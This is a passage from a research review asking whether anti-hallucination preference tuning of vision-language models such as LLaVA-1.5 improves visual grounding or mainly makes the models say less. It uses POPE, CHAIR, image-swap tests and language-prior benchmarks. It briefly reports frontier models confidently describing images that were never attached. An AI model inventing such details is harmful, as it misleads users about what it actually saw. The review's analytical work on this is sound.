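Shifting the base model was enough to reproduce the tuned models' accuracy. On the random set of questions, RLAIF-V lowered accuracy from 88.4 to 82.8 percent and the share of "yes" answers from 40.6 to 33.5 percent. The shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.12 points of RLAIF-V's, and the two gave the same answer to 96.9 percent of the questions. Without the shift, they could have agreed on at most 92.9 percent, because the base model said "yes" 7.1 points more often. Across all four tuned models and all three POPE sets, the shifted base model's accuracy was within 0.79 points of the tuned model's.

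RLAIF-V is the most informative case. CSR barely changed how often the model answered "yes", so the base model was bound to match it closely. HA-DPO gave the same answer as its shifted base model on only 94 to 95 percent of questions, so it did change some individual answers, but without making the model more accurate overall.

Signal-detection theory offers another way to check this result. It separates how well an observer can tell two cases apart from how much evidence the observer needs before saying "yes". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models decide to act, gives the standard formulas:

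$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate}),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(\text{hit rate})+z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

Here $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, $d'$ is sensitivity, and a higher $c$ (the criterion, unrelated to the constant above) means a more cautious observer. A hit is a "yes" about an object that is present, and a false alarm is a "yes" about one that is absent. Half of the POPE questions concern objects that are present, so both rates follow from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers that Lee reports:

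| POPE set | Model | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity $d'$ | Criterion $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Base | 79.0% | 2.2% | 2.82 | 0.60 |
| Random | RLAIF-V | 66.3% | 0.7% | 2.88 | 1.02 |
| Hardest | Base | 79.0% | 8.8% | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| Hardest | RLAIF-V | 66.3% | 2.9% | 2.32 | 0.74 |

RLAIF-V became far more cautious, but its ability to tell present objects from absent ones hardly changed. The small rise in sensitivity on the hardest set may not be real, because these formulas assume that the evidence follows normal distributions with equal spread. Lee's shift doesn't need that assumption, and on the same questions RLAIF-V was 0.17 points less accurate than the shifted base model.

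Alqahtani and colleagues saw a smaller change in the same direction. On the hardest POPE set, 90.3 to 90.7 percent of their tuned models' "yes" answers were right, up from 89.9, but the models recognised 78.1 to 78.3 percent of the objects that were there, down from 79.1. F1 fell from 84.2 to about 83.9. The researchers give no measure of uncertainty, so differences this small may be due to chance.

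A change in how often a model answers "yes" can also look like progress. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) examined contrastive decoding, including a common version called VCD. On one POPE set, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2 to 46.4 percent, closer to the correct 50 percent, and accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 percent. On a different set, where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD raised the share from 54.0 to 63.3 percent and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 percent. A similar effect could explain why the same tuning raises POPE accuracy for one base model and lowers it for another.

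### The same trade-off without training

In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in six methods that reduce hallucination at inference time. They tested each method on the 7B versions of LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. They call a drop in false claims "risk suppression" when it comes from making fewer claims about the image.

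Methods with lower hallucination rates usually had lower coverage. The correlation between the share of captions with a hallucinated object and object recall was 0.73, and the equivalent on AMBER was 0.70. This is partly because two contrastive methods, VCD and M3ID, made the models describe more, which raised both coverage and hallucination.

With only six methods, a correlation of this size is suggestive at best, and there were exceptions. Fazli and colleagues report that two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced hallucination on COCO while preserving recall. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) describes a method that masks a few misleading image tokens. This method had the lowest AMBER hallucination rates in the paper's comparison, and its coverage on LLaVA-1.5-7B was slightly above the original 51.0 percent. Reducing hallucination therefore often lowers coverage, but not always.

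They also tested the methods on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without the image. Most of the methods made fine-grained perception worse. It improved by more than one percentage point in only two of the 18 combinations of model and method. The four preference-tuned models did better. Lee found no significant change in their overall MMStar accuracy, which suggests that tuning did not broadly damage their vision, but not that it improved it.

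Fazli and colleagues show that hallucinations and coverage can fall together without training, which makes it harder to attribute the same pattern in a tuned model to better vision. They did not test any preference-tuned models, and they say that risk suppression describes a pattern in the scores, not a mechanism.

### Newer models and different rewards

Nobody seems to have drawn a stopping curve for a model newer than LLaVA-1.5. The best evidence on a newer one comes from Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Saying Less*, who trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways. Their caption score is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are real, so it is close to Lee's F1. They measured it on AMBER and on COCO, and again on COCO with a longer list of 160 kinds of object:

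| Training | AMBER | COCO | COCO, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

DPO improved all three caption scores here, unlike in the LLaVA-1.5 results. The preference pairs came from Qwen2.5-VL's own responses, judged by a larger model, so either the newer model or the better-matched data could explain the difference. But DPO also lowered the model's accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions, which cover the same kinds of content as the captions, from 83.9 to 71.8 percent.

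GRPO and DAPO are forms of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several captions and learns from the reward each one receives. In detailed descriptions, the average number of separate facts fell from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and to 24.3 with DAPO. Long and colleagues attribute the drop to how these methods assign credit. Every word in a caption shares one reward, so one invented object also counts against the correct sentences around it. And if the training labels don't cover an object, naming it correctly earns no reward.

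Their own method, SCAPO, rewards each part of a sentence separately. A part gains a point for naming a new real object, loses one for including any hallucinated object, and gets a small penalty for naming no object. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced the labels by judging whether each of the 160 kinds of object was present in each of 5,000 images, and the researchers checked random samples by hand. On COCO, SCAPO raised coverage from 64.3 to 73.7 percent and lowered the share of hallucinated objects from 15.1 to 13.4 percent. On AMBER, it raised coverage from 64.0 to 73.2 percent with almost no change in hallucination. It also raised the caption scores of the newer Qwen3-VL by 2.8 points on AMBER and 3.4 on COCO.

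Early stopping can't produce this result, because it never adds an object. Indiscriminate guessing can't either, because it would normally raise the hallucination rate along with coverage. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the model must have made better use of what the encoder supplied. SCAPO rewards labelled objects instead of comparing whole responses, so it isn't preference tuning in the usual sense. But it shows that when training rewards both goals, a model can learn to hallucinate less without mentioning fewer of the objects in the image.

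### What the remaining gain could mean

In Lee's analysis, early stopping doesn't reproduce all of the gain from preference tuning. RLAIF-V kept an advantage of 4.25 to 4.99 CHAIRi points at equal recall on COCO and 3.58 points on AMBER. Less crude ways of shortening the base model's descriptions might work better, so Lee tried some. When asked for a brief description, the base model had a CHAIRi of 11.5 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for early stopping at the same recall. But taking the best of early stopping, a brief description and keeping only the first few sentences barely changed the share of each tuned model's gain that the base model reproduced on COCO (59 percent for RLAIF-V, 77 for CHAIR-DPO and 90 for CSR). On AMBER, RLAIF-V's share rose from 20 to 31 percent, so none of the simple alternatives that Lee tried reproduced most of its gain there.

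Even so, a tuned model can hallucinate less at equal recall without relying more on the image. Suppose the base model mentions a fork in 100 captions and is right in 30. A tuned model that never mentions forks but is otherwise the same avoids 70 hallucinations and loses 30 real objects. If the objects at the end of the base model's captions are right half the time, cutting those captions short until they also lose 30 real objects removes only 30 hallucinations. The tuned model then has 40 fewer hallucinations at equal recall, although the rule it learned doesn't depend on the image.

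Conversely, a model can be using the image well when it leaves out doubtful objects. On the second COCO set, 73 percent of the objects that the base model named were in the image. Of the objects it named but the RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO or CSR model left out, only 39 to 42 percent were, so these models were clearly not dropping objects at random.

However, early stopping is selective too. Lee's figures for the base model stopped at 70 percent recall imply that about 38 percent of the objects lost were real. The tuned models dropped more objects in total while staying about as selective, which counts in their favor, but selectivity alone doesn't show that they had learned to see better.

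The base model already had some of the information needed to leave out the right objects. Lee paired real and hallucinated objects that only the base model had named. The base model had given the real object a higher probability in 68 to 69 percent of pairs, but with a different image this fell to 52 to 54 percent, close to chance. A model could therefore hallucinate less by requiring more confidence before it names anything, which is the captioning equivalent of the shift towards "no" on POPE. Its omissions would depend on the image, but the image would affect its probabilities no more than before.

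Bu and Gao address the same issue in *What Does Anti-Hallucination Training Buy?* (2026). As Lee describes it, they trimmed the base model's captions until their recall matched that of preference-trained LLaVA-1.5-7B models, then measured how many of the remaining removals of hallucinated objects a small fixed classifier could reproduce, beyond what random deletion at similar positions would. On COCO, the classifier accounted for the smallest share of the improvement in RLAIF-V. Two different comparisons thus suggest that RLAIF-V learned something that simple pruning can't easily replace.

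Lee makes no claim about how training caused any of these changes. The 61 percent for RLAIF-V means that a much simpler change to the base model would have produced 61 percent of its CHAIRi gain at the same recall. It doesn't mean that 61 percent of what the model learned was to say less, and the failure to recover objects in longer captions shows that the tuned models do something other than stop early. The study also covers only one base model, with greedy decoding and a single prompt. Testing whether the remaining gain depends on the image requires changing the image. When Lee did this, only RLAIF-V showed a large preference for real objects that depended on having the right image.

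## What happens when the image is removed or swapped

An image ablation removes, degrades or replaces the image while the text stays the same. If the output barely changes, the model was probably getting most of its answer from the text. Measuring the effect of preference tuning requires running the same ablation on the model before and after tuning, which very few studies have done.

### What each kind of ablation can show

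| What the model receives | What a change in the output can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The model uses the image in some way | The model may answer as if it had an image |
| A black or grey image | The model uses the image in some way | The model may refuse, or react to the blank itself |
| The photo with noise added | The answer needs visual detail | Rough shapes may survive the noise |
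| The photo with one object masked | The answer depends on that object | The outline and the surroundings may give the object away |
| Another real photo | The answer depends on this particular photo | The other photo may contain the same object |

*Same Answer, Different Evidence* (2026) points out that removing the whole image measures how much a model relies on it overall but can't show which regions the model used. A model may answer a question about a fork using only the fact that the photo shows a dinner table. Masking the fork tests more directly whether the model used it.

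Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) compared most of these ablations on seven open models in *Seeing without Looking*. On POPE questions about objects that were in the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 97 percent of the time. That fell to 87 percent when they blacked out the object's pixels and to 71 percent when they blacked out the whole rectangle around the object. Both masks leave the rest of the scene visible, and the first also leaves the object's outline. When an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, LLaVA still answered yes 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for the newer Qwen3-VL-32B.

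These answers understate the effect of the masks. Every change to the object shrank the margin between "yes" and "no", often without changing the answer, so probabilities are a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

The effect of deleting image tokens is harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B lost only about 3 percent of their POPE performance when Lan and colleagues randomly deleted three quarters of the tokens. But the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens may have carried some of the deleted tokens' information.

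Replacing tokens with random values can also give misleading results if the model has never received values in that range. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), which tests visual tokens that models use while reasoning, draws random replacements from the same distribution as the real tokens. It also puts the original tokens back in to check that the replacement procedure changes nothing by itself.

### Why a blank image can mislead

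Models can react oddly to a black image because it is still an input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out part of a picture biased image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made them worse at using the rest of the picture. Dropping the blacked-out patches from a vision transformer's input greatly reduced the problem. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared blurred, all-zero and random-noise images as baselines and found that blurring worked best because it disturbed the input least.

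Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why the answers can look normal. Ordinary training pairs each question with a suitable image, so the loss never teaches a model what to do with a blank. If the model fills the gap from the images that usually accompany such a question, then

$$p(a\mid q,\varnothing)\approx p(a\mid q,v^\star)$$

where $a$ is the answer, $\varnothing$ is the blank and $v^\star$ is the most likely image for question $q$. If a knife usually comes with a fork, the model may answer "a fork" both for a blank and for a real photo of one, even if it used the photo.

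Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images that were never attached. The models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the sort common in evaluations, most of them did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

Other inputs can have the opposite effect. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to yes/no questions. With heavy noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 81 percent of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78 percent. With three quarters of the image blacked out, the figures were 5 and 9 percent. A test that counted "unknown" as wrong would make these models look highly dependent on the image under noise, even though they never chose "unknown" when there was no image.

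Training can also change how a model treats blank images without changing much else. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Afterwards, the models no longer gave confident answers to blank images, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the expected type, such as a chest X-ray from another patient. Blank images are easy to recognise, so a tuned model may respond to them differently while still reading real photos exactly as before.

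Swapping in a second real photo avoids much of this. Ahmed and colleagues define a model's grounding as the average KL divergence between its answers to the same question with two different images, either of which could accompany the question.

### Correct answers from distorted images

*Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2025) reports that preference-tuned models still gave the preferred answers even when heavy noise degraded the image. On a sample of 100 images, performance on the original and degraded versions differed by only 9 percent. According to the paper, this suggests that the models had memorised text preferences instead of learning to align their answers with images.

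The result has no matching figure for the model before tuning, so it doesn't show that tuning caused the problem. Suppose noise lowers a tuned model's accuracy from 80 to 71 percent. If the same noise lowered the base model's accuracy from 75 to 66 percent, tuning made no difference to the effect of the noise. A drop from 75 to 50 percent in the base model would instead mean that the tuned model depends much less on the details that noise destroys. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE falls only slightly when most of its image tokens are removed, which suggests that a model can be robust in this way without preference tuning.

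### Lee's image-swap test

Lee made the comparison before and after tuning, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and five preference-tuned versions of it. The test keeps the text fixed and changes only the model and the photo:

1. Take the captions that the base model wrote for 500 COCO images. They contain 3,711 object mentions, of which 3,177 name real objects and 534 name hallucinated ones.
2. Give each caption to the base model and a tuned model along with the correct photo. Record the probability that each model assigns to the first token of every object word, given the caption up to that point.
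3. Calculate how much tuning changed the log-probability of each word, and subtract the average change for hallucinated objects from the average change for real ones.
4. Repeat the calculation with a photo from another caption, and subtract the second result from the first.

For an object word $w$, a photo $m$ and the preceding text $x$, the change due to tuning is

$$d(w,m)=\log\pi_\theta(w\mid x,m)-\log\pi_0(w\mid x,m)$$

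where $\pi_\theta$ is the tuned model and $\pi_0$ the base model. Averaging over real and hallucinated mentions gives the selectivity $S$, and comparing the correct photo $m$ with the other photo $m'$ gives the image dependence $D$:

$$S(m)=\bar d_{\text{real}}(m)-\bar d_{\text{hall}}(m),\qquad D=S(m)-S(m')$$

Selectivity alone doesn't show whether tuning changed how much the model relies on the image. A model that learned to avoid the word "fork" whatever the photo showed would still have positive selectivity if forks were often hallucinated. Suppose tuning lowers the log-probability of a real "knife" by 1 and a hallucinated "fork" by 4, so $S$ is 3. If the drops are the same with a photo of a beach, $D$ is 0 and the effect of tuning on these words didn't depend on the photo. If the drops with the beach photo are instead 2 and 3, $S$ falls to 1 and $D$ is 2.

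Rearranging the terms for a single word shows why this measures a change in reliance:

$$d(w,m)-d(w,m')=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w\mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(w\mid x,m')}-\log\frac{\pi_0(w\mid x,m)}{\pi_0(w\mid x,m')}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of swapping the photo on the tuned model, and the second is its effect on the base model. $D$ is the average of this difference for real objects minus the average for hallucinated ones. The results are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a change of 1 nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7:

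| Model | Change for real objects | Change for hallucinated objects | Selectivity, correct photo | Selectivity, other photo | Image dependence (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | −2.70 | −6.92 | 4.21 | 0.85 | +3.36 (2.71 to 3.98) |
| CHAIR-DPO | −0.03 | −0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.07) |
| HA-DPO | −0.03 | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 | −0.06 (−0.10 to −0.03) |
| CSR | +0.05 | −0.27 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.20 (−0.28 to −0.12) |
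| POVID | +0.12 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 1.04 | −0.62 (−1.13 to −0.14) |

RLAIF-V is the only model with a positive image dependence. It cut the probability of hallucinated objects to about a thousandth, but it also cut the probability of real objects to about a fifteenth on average, which fits with its lower recall.

CHAIR-DPO separated real from hallucinated objects slightly better than the base model did, and its advantage was just as large with the wrong photo. The improvement must have come from something in the text, such as which objects tend to be hallucinated or how late in the caption they appear. A dependence of zero means that, by this measure, CHAIR-DPO relies on photos as much as the base model does, not that it ignores them.

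The negative values mean the photo does less to separate real from hallucinated objects than it did before tuning. The effects for HA-DPO and CSR are small. POVID's is larger but less certain. It is also surprising, because part of POVID's training used noisy images to discourage answers that ignore the picture. But POVID was 1.3 points more accurate than the base model on MMStar, so a lower score on the swap test doesn't imply worse visual ability in general.

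### Why RLAIF-V might be the exception

Part of RLAIF-V's score could come from a general reluctance to name objects. This is because a probability close to 1 falls less than a small one when the odds of both shrink by the same factor. Suppose the base model gives a real object a probability of 0.95 and a hallucinated one 0.5, but gives both 0.05 when the photo is wrong. Tuning then cuts the odds of every object word to a twentieth, whatever the photo shows:

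| Word and photo | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real object, correct photo | 0.95 | 0.487 | −0.67 |
| Hallucinated object, correct photo | 0.50 | 0.048 | −2.35 |
| Either object, wrong photo | 0.05 | 0.003 | −2.95 |

Selectivity is 1.68 with the correct photo and 0 with the wrong one, so image dependence is +1.68 even though tuning applied the same shift everywhere. The base LLaVA-1.5-7B tends to give real objects higher probabilities than hallucinated ones, and this tendency almost disappears with the wrong photo. RLAIF-V's answers on POPE also look much like those of a base model with a uniform shift towards "no". Repeating Lee's calculation with log-odds would show how much of the 3.36 remains, because a uniform shift cancels out on that scale.

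The strength of the training could matter too, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. RLAIF-V changed the probabilities far more than the other methods did. At the ends of sentences in the base captions, it lowered the log-probability of stopping by 9.5 nats, which makes stopping less than a ten-thousandth as likely. But more CHAIR-DPO training might increase that model's selectivity equally with both photos, which would leave its image dependence at zero.

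The feedback and data also differ. For example, RLAIF-V judges each claim separately, and its pairs are closely matched in length, which removes one clue a model could use without the image. But CHAIR-DPO, like RLAIF-V, compares responses sampled from the model and labels them using the image, so sampling from the model and labeling with the image can't be sufficient.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately, and the public models differ in several ways. One useful experiment would be to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the RLAIF-V pairs with and without their images, using the same settings, and run the swap test on both versions. If the version trained without images scored similarly, the images in training couldn't be the cause.

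The test also uses captions that the tuned models did not write. CHAIR-DPO reduces CHAIRi almost as much as RLAIF-V in its own captions, but in the base model's captions it cuts the probability of hallucinated objects by only about 40 percent. Its captions probably diverge from the base model's before they reach many of those objects, and the test can't detect whether those earlier choices depend on the image. All five models are built on LLaVA-1.5-7B, and there seems to be no equivalent test of ordinary anti-hallucination tuning on a newer model.

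### Other comparisons before and after training

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, ran blank-image and swap tests on a model that reads microscope slides of tumours, built from a pathology encoder and the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the swap, they used real slides from two patients with the same type of cancer but opposite findings, such as necrosis in one and none in the other.

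They measured how far the answer probabilities moved between the two slides, on a scale from 0 to 2. A model could also react to irrelevant differences such as staining, so they checked how often a changed answer moved in the right direction, which would be 50 percent by chance. Their blank-image score multiplies accuracy by the share of the errors made without the slide that disappear when the model has it:

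| Training after the same starting point | Blank-image score | Movement between slides | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.70 | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| More supervised training | 12.55 | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| Preference pairs: full slide against one with relevant tiles removed | 13.88 | 0.067 | 57.7% |
| Preference pairs: two real slides with opposite findings | 16.69 | 0.190 | 64.8% |

Training on pairs with removed tiles slightly raised the blank-image score, though the intervals for that score overlap across all four rows. It didn't increase the response to a different real slide, whereas training on pairs of real slides clearly did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to spot the missing tiles instead of comparing the tissue. Both kinds of preference training compare images directly, unlike ordinary DPO, so these results don't show what anti-hallucination tuning does.

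Ye and colleagues made a similar comparison for RL with verifiable rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used 600 pairs of coordinate plots in which the question stays the same but a point moves, so the correct answer changes. A model scores only if it gets both plots right, so giving the same answer to both scores zero. After 400 steps of training on geometry problems with real images and a trainable vision encoder, accuracy on geometry rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent in two runs. But the model got worse at finding a named point and reading its position, and the share of plot pairs it got right fell from 45.5 percent to 40.7 and 41.3 percent.

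## How tuned models do on pictures that contradict expectations

A language-prior benchmark tests models on pictures where the text suggests the wrong answer. For example, a picture might show the Statue of Liberty with a sword, and the question might be what the statue is holding. The text strongly favours "torch", so a model answers correctly only if the image influences its answer more than the text does. If preference tuning makes a model rely more on images, its score on such pictures should rise.

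The approach goes back to VQA v2, a 2017 dataset that pairs each question with two similar photos that have different answers. A model that ignores the photos can get only one of the two right. Later benchmarks mostly use edited or generated pictures, which can contradict expectations far more strongly than ordinary photos.

### Why ordinary benchmarks cannot settle the question

Asadi and colleagues found that frontier models can answer many questions in ordinary benchmarks without the picture. A tuned model could therefore gain or lose points on such a benchmark just because its text-only answers changed.

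Benchmark designers often look for these questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This catches too few, because GPT-5.1, as noted earlier, does better when the prompt doesn't mention the missing image, a condition Asadi and colleagues call mirage mode. Scores were higher in mirage mode for 23 of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, and higher for five when the model was told the image was missing and asked to guess.

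One proposed explanation is that, when told to guess, a model answers cautiously from clues in the question, while in mirage mode it also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. Consistent with this, telling Gemini 3 Pro which benchmark the questions came from raised its accuracy without images. But the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that a model may produce mirage answers either by answering from the text alone or by answering from a false picture that the text evokes. To measure how much the text helps, they compared how likely the correct answer was when the model was given the full question and when it was given only "What is the answer?". On the small model Ovis2.5-2B, the full question made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro, but about a third less likely on a radiology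 benchmark that also produced many mirage answers. They present the two-source explanation as a hypothesis because they haven't tested it by intervening on the model.

Asadi and colleagues' filter, B-Clean, uses mirage mode to choose which questions to keep:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images, and don't mention that they are missing.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answers correctly.
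3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the removed questions and any public training set, and remove the questions it can answer too.
4. Test all the models, with images, on what remains.

They ran the procedure without its optional step on GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking on two of those benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 76.0 to 67.1 percent on MMMU-Pro and from 61.5 to 15.4 percent on MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark.

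These numbers understate how much the images matter. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58 percent of them, and the filter would remove all of those. The remaining questions are ones on which every model's guess was wrong, which probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among MicroVQA's five options.

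A fair comparison of a model before and after preference tuning requires removing the questions that either version guesses correctly without the image. If only the base model's correct guesses decided what to remove, all of its guesses on the remaining questions would be wrong, while some of the tuned model's new guesses would be right. The tuned model would then seem to use the images more even if neither version used them at all. No before-and-after comparison on a benchmark filtered with both versions seems to have been published.

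### How the language-prior benchmarks work

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, introduced ViLP, which has 300 questions with three pictures each. One question asks for the tall animal with the longest neck. One picture shows the expected giraffe, while the others show different animals with very long necks, such as an elephant. For an unexpected answer $a_{\text{test}}$, a question $x$ and a picture $m$, the design requires

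$$P(a_{\text{prior}}\mid x)\ \text{high},\qquad P(a_{\text{test}}\mid x)\ \text{low},\qquad P(a_{\text{test}}\mid x,m)\ \text{high}$$

where $a_{\text{prior}}$ is the expected answer and $P$ stands for what a person would think. GPT-4o's answers without pictures fit the design. It gave the expected answer 92.3 percent of the time and never gave an unexpected one.

Each ViLP question comes in two versions, one with a true but misleading fact that points to the expected answer and one without it. Models must reply with one word. This makes it hard to score well by learning to answer "no", but a model can also fail because of its format. Cambrian-8B did not follow the one-word instruction in 62 percent of cases. On the unexpected pictures, people scored 98.3 percent, GPT-4o 66.2 percent and LLaVA-1.5-7B 29.7 percent. Luo and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier.

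A model can also fail on an unexpected picture because it doesn't recognise the object or lacks the relevant knowledge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, check for this before they test the prior. For the Statue of Liberty, the checks are:

- **Knowledge:** With a normal picture, the model must judge by common sense that the statue holds a torch and not a sword.
- **Perception:** With the sword picture, it must accept that the statue is there and reject an umbrella.
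- **Willingness to contradict common sense:** With the sword picture and a sentence describing it, the model must accept "sword" and reject "torch".
- **Language prior:** It must do the same from the picture alone.

Each check contains one true and one false statement, and the model must judge both correctly, so a model that always answers "false" scores zero. The final score covers only the situations where the model passed the other three checks. The benchmark has 302 situations, most with several pictures in different styles.

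*HallusionBench* (2023) has 1,129 yes/no questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps and famous illusions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains that some of the questions make no sense without the figure, while others have an answer that a model might already know. Many figures come with an edited version that changes the answer. For example, a question might ask whether two lines are equally long, first about a classic illusion in which they are, and then about an edited copy in which one is longer. The benchmark reports ordinary accuracy and also how often a model gets every version of a question right, which a model can't do by always giving the same answer if the edit reverses the correct one.

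*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents POPEv2, a benchmark that pairs 500 COCO training photos with copies in which a black patch covers one object. Models have to answer whether the object is in the original and whether it is in the copy. In one example from the paper, the patch hides a laptop in front of a woman and a girl, and LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL all still answered that there was a laptop. The benchmark counts this as an error, although a laptop is a reasonable guess about what is behind the patch.

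Half of the correct answers are "yes", as in POPE, but before preference tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B leans strongly towards "yes" on these photos. It correctly answered "yes" for 95.4 percent of the visible objects but "no" for only 49.0 percent of the covered ones, so a shift towards "no" could raise its accuracy considerably.

### What VLind-Bench shows about RLHF

Lee, Kim and colleagues report that RLHF methods for reducing hallucination can also reduce reliance on language priors. Their main evidence is that OmniLMM-12B and MiniCPM-V-2, both tuned with RLHF-V, scored 81.4 and 68.1 percent on the final test, compared with 58.6 percent for the much larger LLaVA-NeXT-72B. But these are different models with different training data, and the paper has no results for OmniLMM or MiniCPM-V-2 without RLHF-V.

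The ranking also depends on the prompt. With a prompt for step-by-step reasoning instead of just "true" or "false", OmniLMM fell to 50.8 percent and MiniCPM-V-2 to 56.4 percent, while LLaVA-NeXT-72B rose to 72.8 percent. The smaller models often gave their answer before any reasoning, so part of their decline may come from trouble following the instruction.

Lee, Kim and colleagues report results before and after preference tuning for only one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was tuned with RLAIF-V. The base model scored zero on both the knowledge and the perception checks, so it never reached the final test. It can recognize objects, since it answers most POPE questions correctly, so it probably scored zero because it gave the same answer to both statements in every pair. Its language model, Vicuna-7B, also scored zero on the knowledge check when tested without pictures.

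After RLAIF-V, LLaVA passed 17.9 percent of the knowledge checks and 8.3 percent of the perception checks, and scored 25.0 percent on the final test. The final score covers at most 25 of the 302 situations, because the model passed the perception check on only that many. Random true/false answers would also get both statements right 25 percent of the time. Tuning clearly changed how the model responds to this prompt, but the result is almost no evidence about its language prior.

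Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that RLHF-V works because people correct only the hallucinated segments, so the model has to use the image to tell the responses apart. The reward-model experiments described earlier are evidence against this, since a model could usually pick the preferred response in RLHF-V pairs without the images.

### ViLP and POPEv2 before and after tuning

Luo and colleagues provide the comparison that VLind-Bench lacks. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after several kinds of tuning, including training on the RLHF-V data:

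| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unexpected pictures, with misleading fact | Expected pictures, with the same fact | Unexpected pictures, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.7% | 71.3% | 37.7% |
| HA-DPO | 33.0% | 74.3% | 38.5% |
| RLHF-V | 29.5% | 75.0% | 36.3% |
| SIMA | 27.8% | 68.7% | 36.2% |
| V-DPO | 29.5% | 72.7% | 37.8% |
| Text-DPO | 31.3% | 71.7% | 37.8% |

SIMA tunes a model on its own responses, V-DPO is a variant of DPO meant to make the image guide responses more, and Text-DPO is Luo and colleagues' run of ordinary DPO. Their scores on unexpected pictures with the misleading fact changed by −1.8 to +3.3 points. With 600 such pictures, a score near 30 percent has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so none of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce. Image-DPO, which compares images instead of responses, gained 4.5 points.

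HA-DPO's gain of 3.3 points amounts to 20 pictures, and it shrinks to five pictures when the prompt contains no misleading fact. General distrust of facts in the prompt could produce this difference but is an unlikely explanation, because HA-DPO's score also rose on the expected pictures. The same facts point to the right answer there, so distrust should have lowered the score.

On POPEv2, tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B with HA-DPO raised the share of covered objects for which it answered "no" from 49.0 to 53.6 percent. Li, Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that the share of visible objects it recognised fell from 95.4 to 94.4 percent. Sensitivity, the $d'$ of signal-detection theory, rose only from 1.66 to 1.68, so most of the change looks like a slight shift towards answering "no". POVID raised the share of "no" answers for covered objects to 62.8 percent. The other scores reported for POVID contradict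 each other, and the model's sensitivity was 1.77 or 2.13, depending on which is right. The model may therefore have become better at detecting that objects were missing.

A method called Obliviate raised this score substantially without improving the model's vision. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained only the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into word probabilities. They trained it to make hallucinated parts of the model's own captions less likely, and also used ordinary training on correct answers. Afterwards, the model denied 84.2 percent of covered objects, up from 49.0 percent, but recognised only about 82 percent of visible objects, down from 95.4 percent.

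Sensitivity rose from 1.66 to 1.92, so the new output layer used the internal state somewhat better. But even if sensitivity had stayed at 1.66, the same shift towards "no" would have raised the share of covered objects the model denied to about 81 percent. Obliviate isn't preference tuning, but a preference-tuned model could also improve on covered objects by answering "no" more often.

### False premises in the question

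A question can also contradict a picture by assuming something that isn't there. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built HalluScope to separate this cause of hallucination from poor vision and from the habit of expecting objects that usually appear together. For a photo of a baseball game with no baseball cap, it asks:

- whether there is a baseball bat, which is present;
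- whether there is a statue, which is absent and unrelated to the scene;
- whether there is a baseball cap, which is absent but likely in such a scene;
- what logo is on the batter's baseball cap.

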